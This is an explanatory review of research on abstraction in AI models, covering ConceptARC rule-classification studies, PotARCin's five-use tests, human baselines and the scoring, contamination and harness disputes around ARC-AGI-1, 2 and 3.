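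| Stated rules | The model states a general rule, follows it, and can use it on fresh cases. | The model gives the right answer with a rule about some accidental feature, or states a good rule and ignores it. |
| Internal mechanisms | One internal representation serves many different cases, and changing it changes the answers as predicted. | The model handles each case separately, or the representation has no effect on its answers. |
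| Discoveries | The model produces a result that experts can verify and cannot find in earlier work. | Someone finds the result in the literature, or people supplied the main idea. |

Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. A model may fail a new puzzle because it misread the grid. Its score may fall on an altered test because the new version is harder to read, so testers should also give both versions to people. A model's stated rules may not describe what it did, and people can't always explain their own reasoning either. A representation researchers find inside a model may play no part in its answers. A discovery made with a model is hard to interpret without knowing how many failed attempts came first, or how much searching the model did.

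Because these weaknesses differ, the five kinds of evidence can partly check one another. A model that solves a new puzzle, states a sensible rule and applies the rule to further cases is unlikely to have relied on a lucky shortcut. Most of the studies below combine two or three kinds of evidence.

### The rules behind right answers

Beger and colleagues asked models for their rules as well as their answers. They tested three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) on ConceptARC. The benchmark has 480 items, with ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts and three test grids for each puzzle. The models received the grids either as text, with digits for colours, or as images. In some conditions they could also write and run Python code. The human answers came from the 2023 study that introduced ConceptARC, in which participants saw images.

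The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended if it captured the designers' idea, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. One person classified each rule and another reviewed the classification. When four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85 per cent on average, so the categories are usable but imprecise.

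| Percentages, medium reasoning effort | Correct grids, text, no tools | Correct text grids with an unintended or incorrect rule, tools | Correct grids, images, tools | Intended rules, images, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 27.2 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 18.6 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| People | not tested | 7.3 (images, no tools) | 73 (no tools) | not known |

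o3's accuracy with text was 77.1 per cent, slightly higher than people's 73 per cent with images. With tools, o3 scored 75.6 per cent, but about 27 per cent of its correct answers rested on a rule that was unintended or did not fit the demonstrations. Without tools, that share was about 32 per cent. Among people, it was about 7 per cent.

Some of the unintended rules were ingenious. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This gave the right answer because a partly hidden shape has fewer visible cells, but it would fail if the top shape were sparse. In other puzzles, o3 recoloured each cell to match most of its neighbours, when the intended rule was to remove specks of noise from around an object.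 In their rules, the models also referred to cells, rows and values more often than people did, and to objects and shapes less often.

The practical importance of such rules depends on how well they carry over to a new grid, and the published percentages allow a rough check. With text and tools, o3 stated the intended rule for about 275 items and produced the correct grid for 264 of them, or 96 per cent. It stated an unintended rule for about 137 items and got 76 of those right, or 55 per cent. Gemini's figures are about 95 and 54 per cent. For both models, then, unintended rules that fitted every demonstration failed on the test grid almost half the time. Part of the gap between intended and unintended rules is true by definition, because the intended rule decides which grid counts as correct. The puzzles that led to unintended rules may also have been harder.

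The pattern reversed when the puzzles were shown as images. Gemini, Claude and o3 all stated the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid, and without tools none of them got even 6 per cent of the grids right. Those scores probably understate the models' grasp of the concepts, because the researchers found signs of misperception, such as a wrong grid size or a misplaced object, in about half of o3's answers to the image puzzles and three-quarters of Gemini's, even with tools. Formatting also lowered Claude's score on text without tools, which rose from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format, for instance with commas or extra brackets.

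The stated rules came from the models' answers, not their chains of thought, so a model could in principle have worked out the grid in one way and described another. The researchers found that the rule matched the grid, whether or not the grid was correct, in over 90 per cent of the cases they could assess. This is some evidence that the models used the rules they stated, though it doesn't prove it.

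The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. The 2023 experimenters kept people's rules only for correct answers, and about 19 per cent of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises the share of unintended and incorrect rules from about 7 per cent to about 9 per cent. If none of the missing or unclear rules had been the intended one, the share would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That's unlikely, since a vague description doesn't necessarily mean a bad rule, and people's clear rules were overwhelmingly the intended ones. But the size of the gap between people and o3 depends on how people would have explained those answers if asked again.

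People also saw colours, while the models received digits. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim that models' high scores on this text format show humanlike abstraction, and that this claim fails however well people would do with digits. This is fair, but it leaves open how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format rather than the solvers.

The three models have since been superseded, but a small follow-up tested a newer one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers took puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2. The rules stayed the same, yet the model's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from about 79 to 65 per cent, averaged over two runs. The researchers suggest that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. Unfamiliar punctuation may also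 be harder for the model to read, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### One rule, ten test grids

A shortcut can easily give the right answer on one test grid but is less likely to do so on all ten. Mondorf and colleagues therefore built a program that generates puzzles like those in ConceptARC by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. For example, it might draw a hollow rectangle with red markers around and inside it, select the markers inside, and turn them green. They used the program to create ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They reviewed every puzzle by hand to make sure the demonstrations determined the rule.

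The tests covered only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so that others could repeat the work. The best of the eight, Qwen3.5-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 63.48 per cent of the test grids. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and the model solved at least one of them for 93.21 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23.17 per cent.

If the model had had an independent 63 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten about 1 per cent of the time (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). It did so far more often, which means that it did well on some puzzles and badly on others. Still, a solver who has the rule and applies it correctly should get all ten right, so the low share of puzzles with all ten solved must reflect some mixture of partial rules, shortcuts and errors in applying the rule. Flawed puzzles are a less likely cause, since at least one of the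 models got all ten grids right on 68.88 per cent of the puzzles.

Two comparisons in the study show how much a score depends on what a system has seen before. The eight models averaged 54.39 per cent on the original ConceptARC and 31.18 per cent on the new puzzles. The original has been public since 2023, so some models may have trained on it, although the new puzzles may also be harder. The second comparison used a tiny vision model trained from scratch on the new puzzles. With three training examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten grids for 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, this rose to 58.3 per cent, better than any of the large models. The tiny model outscored Qwen because it had more practice on these particular rules, not because it has more general reasoning ability.

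The study then looked for abstraction across tasks. After Qwen3.5-27B had read a puzzle's three demonstrations, the researchers recorded the numbers passing through its layers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. To test whether similar puzzles ended up close together, they measured the probability that a puzzle lies closer to another with the same label than to one with a different label. The chance level is 50 per cent.

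Puzzles with similar layouts lay closest together in the early layers, but in the later ones the action, such as moving or recolouring, mattered most. In layer 39 the figure was 73.4 per cent for puzzles that shared an action and 64.5 per cent for those that shared a ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside". Visual resemblance explained little of this, because the figure for actions dropped only to 71.6 per cent when the researchers compared puzzles whose grids looked alike.

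So the model appears to represent what two superficially different puzzles require it to do. This counts as abstraction on the ordinary definition because it leaves out surface details, although the test's designers had a different classification in mind. The finding is only a correlation. Nobody has yet tested whether moving one of these internal states towards the "recolour" cluster makes the model start recolouring things.

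ConceptARC-100 did not test the strongest proprietary models. Its main results also include no scores for people, so we don't know how many people would get ten out of ten.

### One rule, five uses

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than apply it. They can also explain it, spot mistakes and make up an example. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, turned this thought into a test. After showing a model the demonstrations for an ARC puzzle, they asked it, in separate sessions, to do five things:

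- write a program that carries out the rule
- say which of five new pairs of grids obey it
- invent a pair that obeys it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, mostly with low reasoning effort. On the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the models got 63 to 89 per cent of the ordinary test grids right, but they passed all five of the other tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote for the study, the models got 17 to 64 per cent of the ordinary grids right and passed all five other tests on 1 to 8 per cent of the puzzles.

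Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Multiplying the five separate scores for Gemini, the best performer on the public puzzles, gives 40 per cent, but it passed all five tests on 58 per cent of the puzzles. Its successes therefore tended to fall on the same puzzles, as they would if it had properly grasped some rules and not others. The combined score is a demanding standard, and we can't use it to compare models with people, because the team did no formal human study. They kept a new puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it found the right output.

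The five tests also showed differences between models that their standard ARC-AGI-1 scores did not. Kimi got fewer ordinary grids right than MiniMax, 63 per cent against 73, but passed all five tests nearly twice as often. Gemini and Claude were almost level on ordinary grids, but Gemini was about 20 points ahead on passing all five tests. A buyer or forecaster who relied on the standard scores would have ranked these models wrongly for jobs that involve using a rule flexibly.

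The most striking result is that models' wrong answers often contradicted rules the models had correctly written down in another session. The researchers looked at cases in which a model had written a program that was right on all the puzzle's original examples but had then answered one of the other questions wrongly. On the public puzzles, 79 per cent of these wrong answers disagreed with the model's own program.

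This sounds worse than it is. If a program is right and an answer is wrong, the two are almost bound to disagree, so the percentage mainly confirms that a bad program wasn't to blame. A more informative measure is how often a model went wrong after writing a correct program. For GPT-5.4 on the public puzzles, the published counts give 3 per cent of its judgments about pairs, 13 per cent of its attempts to work backwards and 18 per cent of its invented examples. Each question also came in a fresh session, in which the model could not see its program, so it had to work out the rule again every time, whereas a person would probably remember it. The errors show that the model doesn't reliably arrive at the same rule, which is a weakness, but a harness that kept the program available might remove much of it.

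A further experiment took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and gave the model ten new versions of each puzzle's questions. It failed at least one version for 15 of the 20 puzzles. Even when the model seemed to have mastered a puzzle, passing once was a poor guide to whether it would pass every time.

### How people do on the same kind of puzzle

People are the implied standard in all of these studies, so it matters how well they do. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people CogARC, a set of 75 puzzles from ARC's public training set, and recorded every move. Each person had up to three attempts at a puzzle and learned after each one whether it was right.

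A supervised group of 40 solved about 90 per cent of the puzzles, and an online group of 220 solved about 80 per cent of those they reached. (The second figure leaves out 13 people who solved ten puzzles or fewer.) The online group did worse on first attempts, with success rates that ranged from 12 to 98 per cent depending on the puzzle and a median of 74 per cent. A machine that gets a quarter of such puzzles wrong on a single attempt is therefore not obviously worse than an ordinary person. People who make mistakes this often on single grids might also do quite badly on a standard that requires ten correct grids in a row.

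Ahn and colleagues found that people often made the same mistakes. On many puzzles, at least five people submitted exactly the same wrong grid. In one puzzle, which required completing a rotated pattern, 54 people gave the right answer at the first attempt, but more than 54 gave one of three particular wrong answers. Most of them had presumably inferred a different rule from the examples than the designer intended. We wouldn't say that these people can't think abstractly. The tendencies that let people learn from two or three examples also lead many of them to the same wrong rule.

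Practice made people faster at starting a puzzle but no more accurate, and their accuracy declined slightly over a session of up to two hours, perhaps from tiredness. This is roughly what we'd expect of a test of fluid intelligence. AI developers, however, can train a model on large numbers of ARC puzzles beforehand, and Beger, Yi and Mitchell note reports that the training of both o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 included the public ones. A person and a model may therefore reach the same score in quite different ways.

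### A different abstraction, or none

In each of the studies, models often solve these puzzles with rules that people wouldn't choose. The models may lack abstraction and make up for it with tricks, or they may form abstractions of their own. The examples suggest that both happen, and that it helps to look at what each rule leaves out.

Some of the rules in the study by Beger and colleagues are hardly abstract. In a puzzle about completing a shape to match a grey template, o3 ignored the template and chose the final shape according to the number of coloured cells in each demonstration. Its rule was in effect a list with one entry for each example, a very small version of Block's table.

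Gemini's rule for a puzzle about "inside and outside" changed a coloured cell to black if the cell touched a black region that reached the edge of the grid. The researchers classified this as unintended because it relies on connections between neighbouring cells rather than on containment. But "outside" means, more or less, the region from which you can reach the edge without crossing a boundary, and a mathematician might well define it that way. The rule doesn't depend on colour, size or shape and should work on many new grids, so it looks like a good abstraction, though not the intended one.

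The rule about colour numbers falls somewhere between these, since it's general but tied to an arbitrary code. An abstraction like this is worth little because it depends on an arbitrary detail, not because it differs from ours. We can test a rule's worth by varying the things that shouldn't matter and checking whether it still works, without assuming that the human way is the right one. By that standard, the rules in these studies range from useless to excellent.

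How much it matters that a model's rule is unhumanlike also depends on how correctness is judged. A mathematical proof can be valid even if the idea behind it would never have occurred to a person. But in much ordinary work, people explain what they want with a few examples. Someone who shows a new colleague three corrected invoices is assuming that they will both generalise in the same way. A model that generalises differently will sometimes do the wrong thing even though its rule fits all three invoices, so we should expect humanlike abstraction to matter more in that kind of work than in fields where the answer can be checked.

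## Learning an unfamiliar rule from few examples

François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which introduced the original ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Someone who works out a colleague's wishes from three corrected invoices, for example, has learned efficiently. Chollet argued that skill at one task, such as chess, is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or hand-written rules.

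### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is:

intelligence = (skill gained × distance of the task from what the learner knows) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator is larger when a learner gets good at something unlike anything it has met before, and the denominator is larger the more the learner knew at the start and the more practice it needed.

Suppose a person and a program learn the same board game. The person has never played anything quite like it and practises for an evening. The program has already played a huge number of games with nearly the same rules. Skill and distance are scored from 0 to 1, and knowledge and experience are in arbitrary units.

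| | Skill gained | Distance | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Program | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 | 990 | 0.0001 |

The program plays better, but its result is 200 times lower. Its long practice lowers the result in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by making the new game less different from what it has already practiced.

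Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and defines its quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that do certain jobs. No general method can find those lengths, so nobody can calculate the exact result for a real system. The ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. They require only core knowledge and come with only a few examples, which is meant to hold the solver's prior knowledge and practice steady. Each puzzle also has a different rule, which is meant to keep it far from anything the solver has practiced. The score measures only skill, so it stops reflecting intelligence if a solver has had much more relevant practice than the designer assumed.

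A model that learns inefficiently can still put people out of work, because its developer can train it once, at great expense, and then run thousands of copies. Efficient learning matters most for tasks with little data, such as a new line of research or a job that exists in only one firm.

### Two sets of grid puzzles

AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. In the first public contest, in 2020, 913 teams competed and the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the demonstrations. LLMs did worse. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to figures from Chollet quoted by Willison (2024). The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training,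 which adjusts a network's weights during the test using the puzzle it is solving.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on these puzzles within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. o3 was a reasoning model, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that LLMs that don't reason before answering still did badly on the puzzles in March 2026. Letting models work through a problem had improved scores far more than making them bigger.

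OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, so the format was not new to it. But the test used 100 separate, unpublished puzzles to detect overfitting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples that don't carry over to new cases. ARC Prize calls this set semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to its developer's servers, where they could leak. It keeps other puzzles fully private for its contests.

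In March 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set of puzzles in the same format. A solver may have to combine several rules, apply them in order, or work out what a shape stands for. More than 400 untrained people tried the new puzzles, which took them about 300 seconds each on average, compared with 30 for the old ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and that the top score was 24 per cent. Commercial models did better on this set too. By the end of that contest, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54 per cent for a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a puzzle. Poetiq's system improved its solution to each puzzle over several rounds.

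ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games. The table lists notable scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI, but percentages can't be compared across versions. The scores listed for the first two versions are milestones that newer models have exceeded.

| Version | Date | System | Score (per cent) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20 | Private puzzles |
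| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5 | Private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7 | Semi-private puzzles, $10,000 limit |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 87.5 | 172 times the computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24 | Private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | $2.20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | End of 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | $30 a puzzle |
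| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | Semi-private games, official set-up |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | Semi-private games, official set-up |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | Semi-private games, Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 | Semi-private games, Provider Adapter harness |

### Practice on generated puzzles

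ARC Prize no longer believes that its grid puzzles are unfamiliar to AI models, which makes the rising scores weaker evidence of fluid intelligence. When it was checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC puzzles use 3 for green and 6 for magenta, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. With ten colours to choose from, a random guess would get both right about once in 90 tries.

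So Gemini had almost certainly been trained on ARC material and recognised it from the layout of the digits. The exposure may have been accidental, since puzzles, solutions and discussions had been on the web since 2019. Recognising the format doesn't show that Gemini had seen the private test puzzles, or how much knowing the format helped. GPT-5.2's score dropped when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with other symbols, which suggests that familiarity helps models somewhat.

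ARC Prize worries more about generated puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style and then solve them. A program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, then repeats the cycle. After millions of such puzzles, a new private puzzle is quite likely to resemble one that the model has practised. By Chollet's formula, the same skill is then evidence of less intelligence, because the model has more experience and the new puzzle is closer to that experience. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize says it believes that leading reasoning models had absorbed both sets of grid puzzles in some such way, "either incidentally or intentionally". The only example published there is the Gemini transcript, which is better evidence that the model was familiar with ARC than that it had practised on huge numbers of puzzles.

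Specialised practice can produce a high score on ARC-AGI-1 without anything we'd call general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data alone and unable to do anything except ARC puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on a single chip. With two attempts at each puzzle, it solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, but it scored only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. These are the company's own figures, and ARC-AGI-2 is harder for every solver, so the drop doesn't come only from unfamiliarity.

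A novelty test is meant to measure how well a system handles tasks it hasn't practised, so a score is much weaker evidence of that if the system has practised many puzzles like those in the test. Such practice isn't cheating. A person who does a logic puzzle every morning also gets better at logic puzzles, and is still inferring the rules.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 with this problem in mind. Of its 135 games, only 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for the contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. To check that two games differed enough, the developers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common.

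Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. A model receives the grid as text. Its instructions amount to "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," plus a request to state its next action. They don't explain what the keys do, what the shapes are, or what counts as winning.

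A player therefore has to do several things that a grid puzzle never required. It must explore, because the information it needs appears only when it acts. It must also guess the goal. A grid puzzle's demonstrations show what a finished answer looks like, but in a game the player may learn what counts as winning only by winning a level. It then has to plan a series of moves and revise the plan when something unexpected happens. The first level is easy, and random play sometimes solves it. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels recombine what the player has already discovered into harder puzzles.

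In July and August 2025, before the full release, ARC Prize ran a contest on a few early games. The winner, a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the image on the screen, scored 12.58 per cent on hidden games. The runner-up built a map of the game's states. Both mainly searched for a winning combination by trying many actions, and ARC Prize wanted a score that would give such methods little credit.

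### The squared score and the human baseline

For each level a player completes, the score compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and a machine needs 20, the machine gets (10 ÷ 20)² = 25 per cent. A machine that needs 100 gets 1 per cent, although in practice ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number. Thinking, running code and other steps that leave the game unchanged don't count as actions. A player that beats the baseline can earn up to 115 per cent on a level, which helps make up for a weak level elsewhere in the same game. (The formula printed in the paper squares this cap as well, which would allow 132 per cent, but the text gives 115 as the maximum.)

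Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, a total of 21. Suppose a machine matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions as people do on the third and never completes the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or about 18 per cent, even though it completed half the levels. The overall score is the average across games.

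A score of 30 per cent therefore need not mean that a machine solved 30 per cent of the games. A machine that completed every level but used 1.8 times as many actions as people would score about 31 per cent. So could one that matched people on some games and got nowhere on the rest. Squaring also makes scores climb steeply as machines become more efficient. A machine that cuts its actions from three times the human number to the human number raises its score from 11 to 100 per cent without completing any more levels.

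The human baseline has changed since the preview. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it used to be the second-best player on each level, which rewarded luck. In one game, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level. In the April 2026 version of the technical paper, ARC Prize calls this the "upper-median" player, the third-best of four or five. The old rule also capped each level at 100 per cent, so players got no bonus for beating people, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch.

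The words "among those who completed the level" matter because many people did not finish the games. ARC Prize (2026) tried each game on around ten members of the public and kept it if at least two of them completed every level. It announced at launch that humans score 100 per cent, but in the published records for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent.

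The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the contrast between 100 per cent for people and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to get the result they wanted. This is partly fair, because the 100 per cent describes what at least two people in a small group could do, not what a typical person does. But the average tester's 48 per cent was still far above AI's score at launch. The user also thought the score was close to a yes-or-no test of whether a machine matches the best people. Models have since scored 7.8, 30.2 and 62.7 per cent, so the test does measure intermediate ability.

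### The harness dispute

At launch, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize measured 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. In less than six months, a test meant to expose a basic weakness of AI had lost most of its difficulty. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how much of that difficulty had come from the models and how much from the harness.

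OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent after it changed two memory settings. Sol's official leaderboard score of 7.8 per cent comes from different games, so it is not directly comparable. The official harness gave Sol its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh at every turn. OpenAI argued that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and that its products let them do so.

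ARC Prize used this simple set-up to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the people who designed its harness. It also thought a future AGI shouldn't need special support. Its strongest example was a harness from Duke University that let a model run code to search its own record of the game. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0 on another game, BP35.

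ARC Prize concluded from this that a harness built with some games in mind doesn't help on games its designers haven't seen. The example is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because the researchers who built these harnesses had worked with three games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, but not TR87. If TR87 was new to them, the harness did help on one unfamiliar game, though it failed on another. The example does show that success on one game doesn't reliably predict success on another.

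Unlike a harness built for these games, OpenAI's two settings contain no advice about grids, levels or goals. They let the model remember what it was thinking, as the human testers could. ARC Prize has since accepted that testing models with the provider's own memory features answers a legitimate question, and it now reports two scores. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning and condenses long records. Astra's best scores under the two harnesses, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, came from different levels of reasoning effort, so it's better to compare scores at the same level.

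| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness (per cent) | Provider Adapter harness (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, but it mattered a lot with the Standard harness, where Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that reasons privately writes less in its visible notes and then loses the private reasoning. ARC Prize hasn't tested this explanation, but the pattern makes it hard to treat the Standard score as a pure measure of ability.

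The harness can't account for the whole rise, though. Sol had much the same memory features when it scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra never scored below 96.7 per cent on the harder semi-private ones. Most of that difference must come from the model. The Provider Adapter figure is probably better for forecasting what a company's AI agent will do, since developers don't sell agents that discard their reasoning after every move. The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different developers.

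### Public games and the 2026 contest

Scores on the public games warrant more caution. To show why, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100 per cent on all 25 games by replaying moves that people made, like a small version of Block's lookup table.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a more serious attempt, an agent called SARBLOH that writes search programs in Python and then commits to a series of moves. In one run it completed 143 of the 183 public levels (78 per cent) in 8.2 hours, typically with 0.77 times as many actions as a human. Its overall score was much lower, at 59.4 per cent, because a missed level counts as zero and the last levels carry the most weight.

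According to the paper's subtitle, perception rather than planning determines results on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had concluded from the 97.1 per cent result on TR87 that perception was not the obstacle, reasoning that a model that can win with the right strategy must be able to read the grid. But a harness that lets the model write code to pick out parts of the grid also helps it perceive the grid, so the TR87 result doesn't rule out perception as the obstacle.

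The official contest, ARC Prize 2026, offers $2 million and limits entrants to open-source systems. The first-round winner, announced after June 30, was Tufa Labs with a program called The Duck. It uses a fairly small Chinese model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which handles each game as a programming problem and can take the board as an image or as text. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, while better base models and image input helped. The third-placed entrant reported that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones, which is a good reason to discount SARBLOH's score somewhat. A second round ran to September 30.

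### What Astra did in the games

Astra's notes are more informative than its score. For each game, Astra invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. One plan for the game s5i5 read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for two coloured mechanisms. The plan omits nearly everything on the screen except the relations that matter for the next moves, so it looks like abstraction in the ordinary sense. Astra also worked partly from these notes, because the Standard harness carries them forward.

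ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more elaborate harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way. It then added programs for the rules of combat, for predicting where the patrols would go, and for comparing its predictions with what happened on the screen. Guessing at a rule, testing it and correcting it is very close to what ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure. The human testers had no such tools, so Astra's results in this harness can't be fairly compared with theirs.

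With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need more exploration than people, but it found that leading models tend either to get stuck or to play about as efficiently as a person once they understand how a game works.

Astra's advantage in number of actions is probably somewhat inflated. A model can think as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The human testers earned $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, so they had a reason to hurry but no reason to save moves. People are still far cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of 55 games, while ARC Prize puts the human cost at $12.78 for each game attempted, plus any bonus.

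### Why a full score isn't AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. Its definition of AGI covers every skill a person can acquire, but the games test only one narrow kind. They have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, and each fits on a small grid. By contrast, learning to run a school or investigate a disease involves disputed goals and results that take months to appear.

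Chollet's formula suggests a further reason. The action count measures how much experience Astra needed inside each game, but leaves out everything it learned beforehand. People also bring decades of experience to the test, so a fair comparison depends on how much of each side's earlier experience was relevant. Games with a clear win can be generated and checked automatically, so a developer could in principle train a model on millions of imitations of the test games, as ARC Prize believes happened with the grid puzzles. ARC Prize's post on Astra gives no information about whether OpenAI did this.

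In the April 2026 version of its paper, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have absorbed plenty of knowledge about it and can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. Astra's success on games built to need very little knowledge is evidence against that claim if the games were new to it, but not if Astra had practised on close imitations.

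ARC tests also provide no evidence either way about whether a system can form a concept that nobody has had before. Their designers restrict the games to core knowledge so that nobody fails for lack of schooling, which means a solver only needs to combine ideas it already has. A perfect score is still good evidence that a system can infer unfamiliar rules.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3*, an unsigned summary from March 2026, it had already begun work on a fourth version and planned a fifth, with roughly one release a year if AI progress justified it. Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, which the commentator Zvi names in *AI #197* as GPT-6.2 Astra. The third version can hardly measure whether a newer model learns any better, because the score on it has already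 reached 99.9 per cent.

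## What happens when familiar problems are altered or made harder

Testers can alter a problem that was almost certainly in a model's training data, rather than look for one that wasn't. If the change leaves the underlying rule intact, a model that has learned the rule should score as well as before, while one that has learned only the usual examples should score worse. Researchers have tried this with alphabets, school arithmetic and classic puzzles, and they disagree about what the drops in score mean.

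### Keeping the rule and changing the setting

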